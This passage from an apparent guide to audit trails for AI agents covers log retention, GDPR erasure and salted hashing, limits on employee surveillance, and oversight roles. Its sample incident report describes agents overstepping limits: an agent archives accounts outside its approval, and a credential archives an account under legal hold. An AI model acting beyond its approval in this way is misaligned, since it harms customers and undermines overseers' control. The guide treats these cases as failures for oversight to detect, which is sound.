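If a company keeps its logs for only a short period, it can delete the records of an incident before anyone notices the problem. In the archiving job, the affected customers hadn't logged in for two years, so many won't notice the change soon. Suppose one of them pays once a year and discovers the problem at her renewal in August 2027, eleven months after the job. If the company deletes its logs after six months, it can't tell her who archived her account or what status it had before.

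Keeping logs for a long time is also risky because they can contain personal data and passwords. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs become a target for attackers and need separate protection. A thief who copies a ten-year archive gets ten years of this material, and lawyers in an unrelated dispute may demand access to it.

Storage cost is a weak argument for deleting item records. Storing three years of compressed item records would cost less than six dollars a month, given a hundred jobs a day and the sizes and prices assumed earlier.

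The company can avoid most of the conflict by setting a different retention period for each kind of record. The periods below are an invented starting point, and a lawyer should check them against the time limits for claims in each country.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Job records, approvals and outcome counts | 7 years | Audits and lawsuits often come late, and these records contain little personal data |
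| Item records and target lists | 3 years, or 7 for exports, permanent deletions and refunds | Customers may complain late, and leaked data can surface after years |
| Previous values | 13 months | This covers a yearly billing cycle, and restoring older values could overwrite legitimate changes |
| Instructions and approval screens for bulk jobs | 13 months | Reviewers need them to judge whether the agent did what people asked |
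| Other prompts, replies and model-stated reasons | 6 months | They are the most likely to contain secrets |

If a lawsuit or investigation begins, the company must suspend deletion of the records it concerns. For high-risk systems, the six-month period in the last row should be at least 184 days.

This schedule works only if the company stores each kind of record separately. If the previous values are inside item records in write-once storage with a seven-year lock, nobody can delete them after 13 months.

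Deleting expired records is also a bulk action, so it should have its own job record that states the rule applied and the range of sequence numbers removed. Otherwise, an auditor may mistake the gap for tampering.

### Erasure requests and hashes

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. People can ask the company to erase their data. The company may refuse if it needs the data for a legal duty or a legal claim, but that exception doesn't cover everything in a log.

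Suppose the customer with account 20931 pays her bill, closes the account and asks for erasure. The company could probably justify keeping the entry showing that an agent archived her account, in case she makes a claim. It would have a much weaker case for keeping the previous value "on_hold", which reveals that she once owed money.

*AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from the German data protection site datenschutz notizen, describes the Act's six-month minimum as a baseline for retention schedules. That is reasonable for high-risk systems. For any other agent, the company can't rely on Article 26 to justify keeping personal data and needs another reason, such as correcting mistakes or investigating security problems.

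Replacing personal data with a hash doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The account numbers in the example have five digits, so there are only 100,000 possibilities. Anyone with a laptop could hash all of them in about a second and see which one matches. A hashed status is even easier to guess, because a database may use only a few status words.

The GDPR calls data pseudonymous if someone needs additional information to link it to a person. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that such data isn't always personal data for every recipient. An external auditor who receives only the final hash of each day's log probably can't identify anyone from it. Hashed account numbers remain personal data for the company, because it has the customer list and can link them to customers.

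If a hash chain keeps the hash of a text after the company has erased the text, someone could recover the text by guessing it and checking each guess against the hash. To prevent this, the software should add a long random value to each text before hashing it, and store that value with the text. When the company erases the text, it must also delete the random value, including any backups. An auditor can still verify the chain after that, but nobody can test guesses.

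### Employees who delegate work to agents

An audit trail of agents is also a detailed record of the people who use them. It shows what the analyst asked for, in her own words, when she asked, and how long the manager spent on the preview. A supervisor could use it to compare employees by how many instructions they give or how many of their jobs fail, although a high failure rate may only mean that someone works with the oldest database.

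If employees think the company keeps the log to judge them, some will probably do the work through private accounts or tools that the company doesn't log. The audit trail would then miss the actions that are most important to record.

Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. National law can go further. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing technical systems that monitor employees. If a company uses AI to score employees from their agent logs, the scoring system could itself count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI for monitoring and evaluating workers.

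Several limits would make the log less useful for surveillance without weakening it as evidence. The company can state the log's permitted uses in writing and exclude performance reviews. Regular reports can group results by action type instead of by person. A search for one employee's activity can require a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the system should log the search. Employees should also be able to see their own records. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI proposal for a ledger that lets users review an agent's actions afterwards, and such a ledger could also show employees what the company stores about their instructions.

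### Who should read the trail

Keeping a log achieves little if nobody reads it. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is a sensible rule for other agents too. In the table below, a control owner is the person responsible for one control, such as the approval step for archiving.

| Reader | How often | What to read | What the reader must be able to do |
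|---|---|---|---|
| Operations team | Daily | Jobs that exceeded their approval, unfinished jobs and unknown outcomes | Pause an agent and restore records |
| Control owners | Weekly | Deviations, denials by rule and new permissions | Change a rule, withdraw a permission or order a planned test |
| Internal audit | Quarterly | A sample of jobs, gaps in the log and searches for individual employees | Report to the board without going through the team that runs the agents |
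| Board or audit committee | Twice a year | One page of results and open weaknesses | Fund a repair, accept a risk or restrict what agents may do |

Urgent matters can't wait for these dates. After a serious incident, the operations team should call the control owner and the legal team the same day rather than email them, given how long OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread.

### A one-page report for the archiving job

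The operations team could send control owners the following report the day after the archiving job. It includes the export that started the same morning and still has no final record.

**Bulk actions by AI agents on 14 September 2026**

| Measure | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 2 jobs: 4,180 accounts to archive and 1,200 contacts to export | Should agents run jobs of this size overnight, when nobody is watching? |
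| Actions outside approval | 180 accounts in the target set, at least 171 of them archived | Suspend archiving jobs, and restore these accounts or ask the manager to review them |
| Jobs with no final record | The export of 1,200 contacts | Find out today whether it ran and who received the data |
| Archiving failure rate | 167 accounts (4.0%) | Decide on each of the three parts below |
| Denied | 96 accounts (2.3%), all under legal hold | Exclude held accounts from the selection |
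| Error | 41 accounts (1.0%), all changed after the software fixed the list | Drop changed accounts from the list just before the start |
| Unknown | 30 accounts (0.7%), of which 22 turned out to be archived | Check the other 8 again, and have software look up such results in future |
| Log coverage for archiving | All 3,993 changes by this job in the database match an item record | No action, but any unmatched change would be a reason to suspend the agent |
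| Most serious open weakness | The software doesn't compare the approved list with the target set | Name an owner and a repair date before archiving jobs resume |
| Second open weakness | The billing agent's credential archived an account that was under legal hold when the job ran | Test every credential, and ask legal staff whether the hold still applied |

The actions outside approval come before the failure rate, which excludes most of them. The weaknesses are listed in order of possible harm. The export needs a quick answer because the GDPR generally gives a company 72 hours after it learns of a personal data breach to notify the regulator.

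Someone outside the team that runs the agent should prepare the report from the audit trail and the database, without relying on the agent's summary. They should save the query used for each figure so that internal audit can recalculate it. If a figure can't be calculated because part of the log is missing, the report should show "not known" and give the reason, since readers would take a zero as good news.

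The board needs a shorter version that shows the volume and the three parts of the failure rate for each action type, the number of jobs that exceeded their approval, and the share of database changes that match the log. Each open weakness should have an owner, a due date and the date it was first reported. If the same weakness appears in two reports in a row, the board can ask the owner why, and can stop agents from using the affected action type until the control is repaired and tested.
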